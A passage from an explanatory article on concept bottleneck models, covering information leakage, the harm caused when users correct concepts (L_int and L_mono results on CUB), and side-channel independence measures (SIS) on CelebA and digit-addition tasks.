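4. A user replaces a wrong Ĉ with the true C. The residual still reflects the old value, so the head now gets U wrong and the prediction is off by 10. The average squared error rises to 1.

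Sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits here, the entropy of a 1% error rate. The proof contradicts the earlier paper less sharply than it may seem to, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the representation alone can guarantee good interventions, which also depend on the head. L_int would penalise this model heavily, since its one concept makes up the whole list. With more concepts, a similar failure can occur when only some have been corrected and disappear once all have.

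Verghese and colleagues found such failures on CUB. They trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. "Harm" is the increase in average label loss compared with making no corrections.

| Training | Harm after all corrections | Worst harm along the way | Orders with a harmful stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| With L_int and L_mono | not given here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

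Without L_int or L_mono, correcting all the concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. L_int removed that harm, but in nine out of ten correction orders, some stage was still worse than no correction. Verghese and colleagues propose a further penalty, L_mono, to address this. During training, L_mono penalises any increase in the loss from correcting one more concept after a random set. It changes the head and the residual but not the concept predictions.

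The remaining harm was small, and label accuracy was about 78% with or without the new terms. The concepts' mean squared error rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with L_int and to 0.146 with both terms. Harm was greater when the concept list left more of the label unexplained. Verghese and colleagues suggest that the head learns to rely on particular combinations of concepts and residuals, and that a correction creates combinations that did not occur in training.

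### What a user can follow

A model might be impossible to follow even if corrections never make its predictions worse. Suppose a sprite model stores the sprite's shape in a named variable and its corner in a residual. Correcting a wrong shape never hurts, and it fixes the prediction if the sprite is at the bottom right or top left. But a user who sees "heart" next to a prediction of 0 cannot tell that the bottom-left corner is responsible. Likewise, a doctor who sees from a scan that a patient has no metastases has no variable in which to enter this. Successful interventions show that the head uses the named concepts properly, but they give little evidence about what else it uses.

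Removing leakage makes the concepts fully explain the model's prediction, because nothing else then affects it. If the concepts are incomplete, though, they still don't fully explain the label. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with incomplete concepts even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions, but this confuses the prediction with the label. "It is a heart, so the answer is 1" accurately explains the leak-free sprite model's prediction for every heart, including the quarter that it gets wrong.

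The biopsy example suggests a reason to choose the less accurate model, although Espinosa Zarlenga sees no good argument for doing so. A doctor who knows about the metastases can adjust a recommendation that clearly rests on tumour grade alone. If the recommendation already reflects metastases, the same adjustment counts them twice. For a doctor who has no other information about the patient, the more accurate model is probably the better choice, provided the leaked signal is reliable.

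Barbiero and colleagues take a middle position. They consider leakage about the task useful when the concepts are insufficient and the leakage is well controlled, but they consider leakage between concepts always undesirable because it always harms alignment. A practical reason to avoid leakage between concepts is that if the shape variable also stores the size, correcting the size variable leaves the old size in the shape variable. Parisini and colleagues note that such duplication can help a model recover from poor concept predictions, but this improves accuracy without helping a reader interpret the concepts.

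Leakage about the task leaves the named concepts clean only if the model stores it separately from them. Information about the label also spoils alignment if it is stored inside a named variable, as when a value of 0.8 instead of 0.9 for "heart" reveals the corner. Alignment therefore depends on where the model stores the information as well as what it is about.

### Side channels and how to measure them

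When the concepts are incomplete, a side channel can carry the missing information. This is a variable or group of variables Z that the head receives alongside the concepts and that nobody has tied to a human concept. Parisini and colleagues warn that the head may rely on the channel so heavily that it bypasses the concepts.

Havasi and colleagues proposed a completeness score, I(Y;C)/I(Y;C,X), which is 0.189 in the sprite example. It measures the fraction of the available information about Y that the concepts contain, not whether the head uses them. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a linear head that assigns every concept a weight of zero and takes its prediction from one side-channel neuron. If the concepts are complete, the score is 1 even though they play no part in the prediction.

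They instead measure how much the model uses the channel, by running it once normally and once with the channel's value replaced by one that does not depend on the picture. The **Sidechannel Independence Score** (SIS) is the share of pictures for which both runs give the same answer. In the sprite example, a model that uses shape and corner perfectly scores 75%, because without the corner it answers 1 for every heart and 0 for every square.

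The score needs a baseline. With a balanced yes-or-no label, a model that ignores its concepts still scores 50%, because without the channel it always gives the same answer, which is right half the time. If only 5% of pictures had the label 1, it could score 95%. Sampling error is also larger than Debot and Marra suggest. For a score of 60% on 1,000 pictures, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

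SIS can also be used as a training target by penalizing the difference between the two runs. Debot and Marra tested this on CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete, and on a task of adding two handwritten digits, where they are complete. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even when the digits were all they needed. With the penalty, models with flexible heads solved the addition task almost entirely from the concepts. Models whose heads could only combine concepts linearly could not have both accuracy and independence, because the channel had been doing calculations that the head could not. So a side channel can make up for a weak head as well as for missing concepts.

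On CelebA, enforcing independence reduces accuracy, but the loss can be small. The most accurate linear-head model scored 84.94% without the independence penalty and 84.75% with it. For the label "young", the penalty moved much of the head's weight from unnamed channel variables to concepts such as grey hair. It also made models respond more to corrections. Randomly switching off the channel during training is simpler, but it improved SIS less than the penalty did.

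An explicit channel settles part of the dispute, because it lets a designer keep the named variables clean without losing accuracy and measure how often the unnamed information changes the answer. Comparing the model's outputs with and without the channel for a single patient could also show a doctor that the listed concepts do not account for a recommendation. But the measurement does not distinguish a channel that contains signs of metastases from one that contains the stain used by one hospital. To tell these apart, someone has to annotate the suspected factors on a sample of images and test which of them the channel encodes. Designers can then add the factors that matter to the list of concepts.
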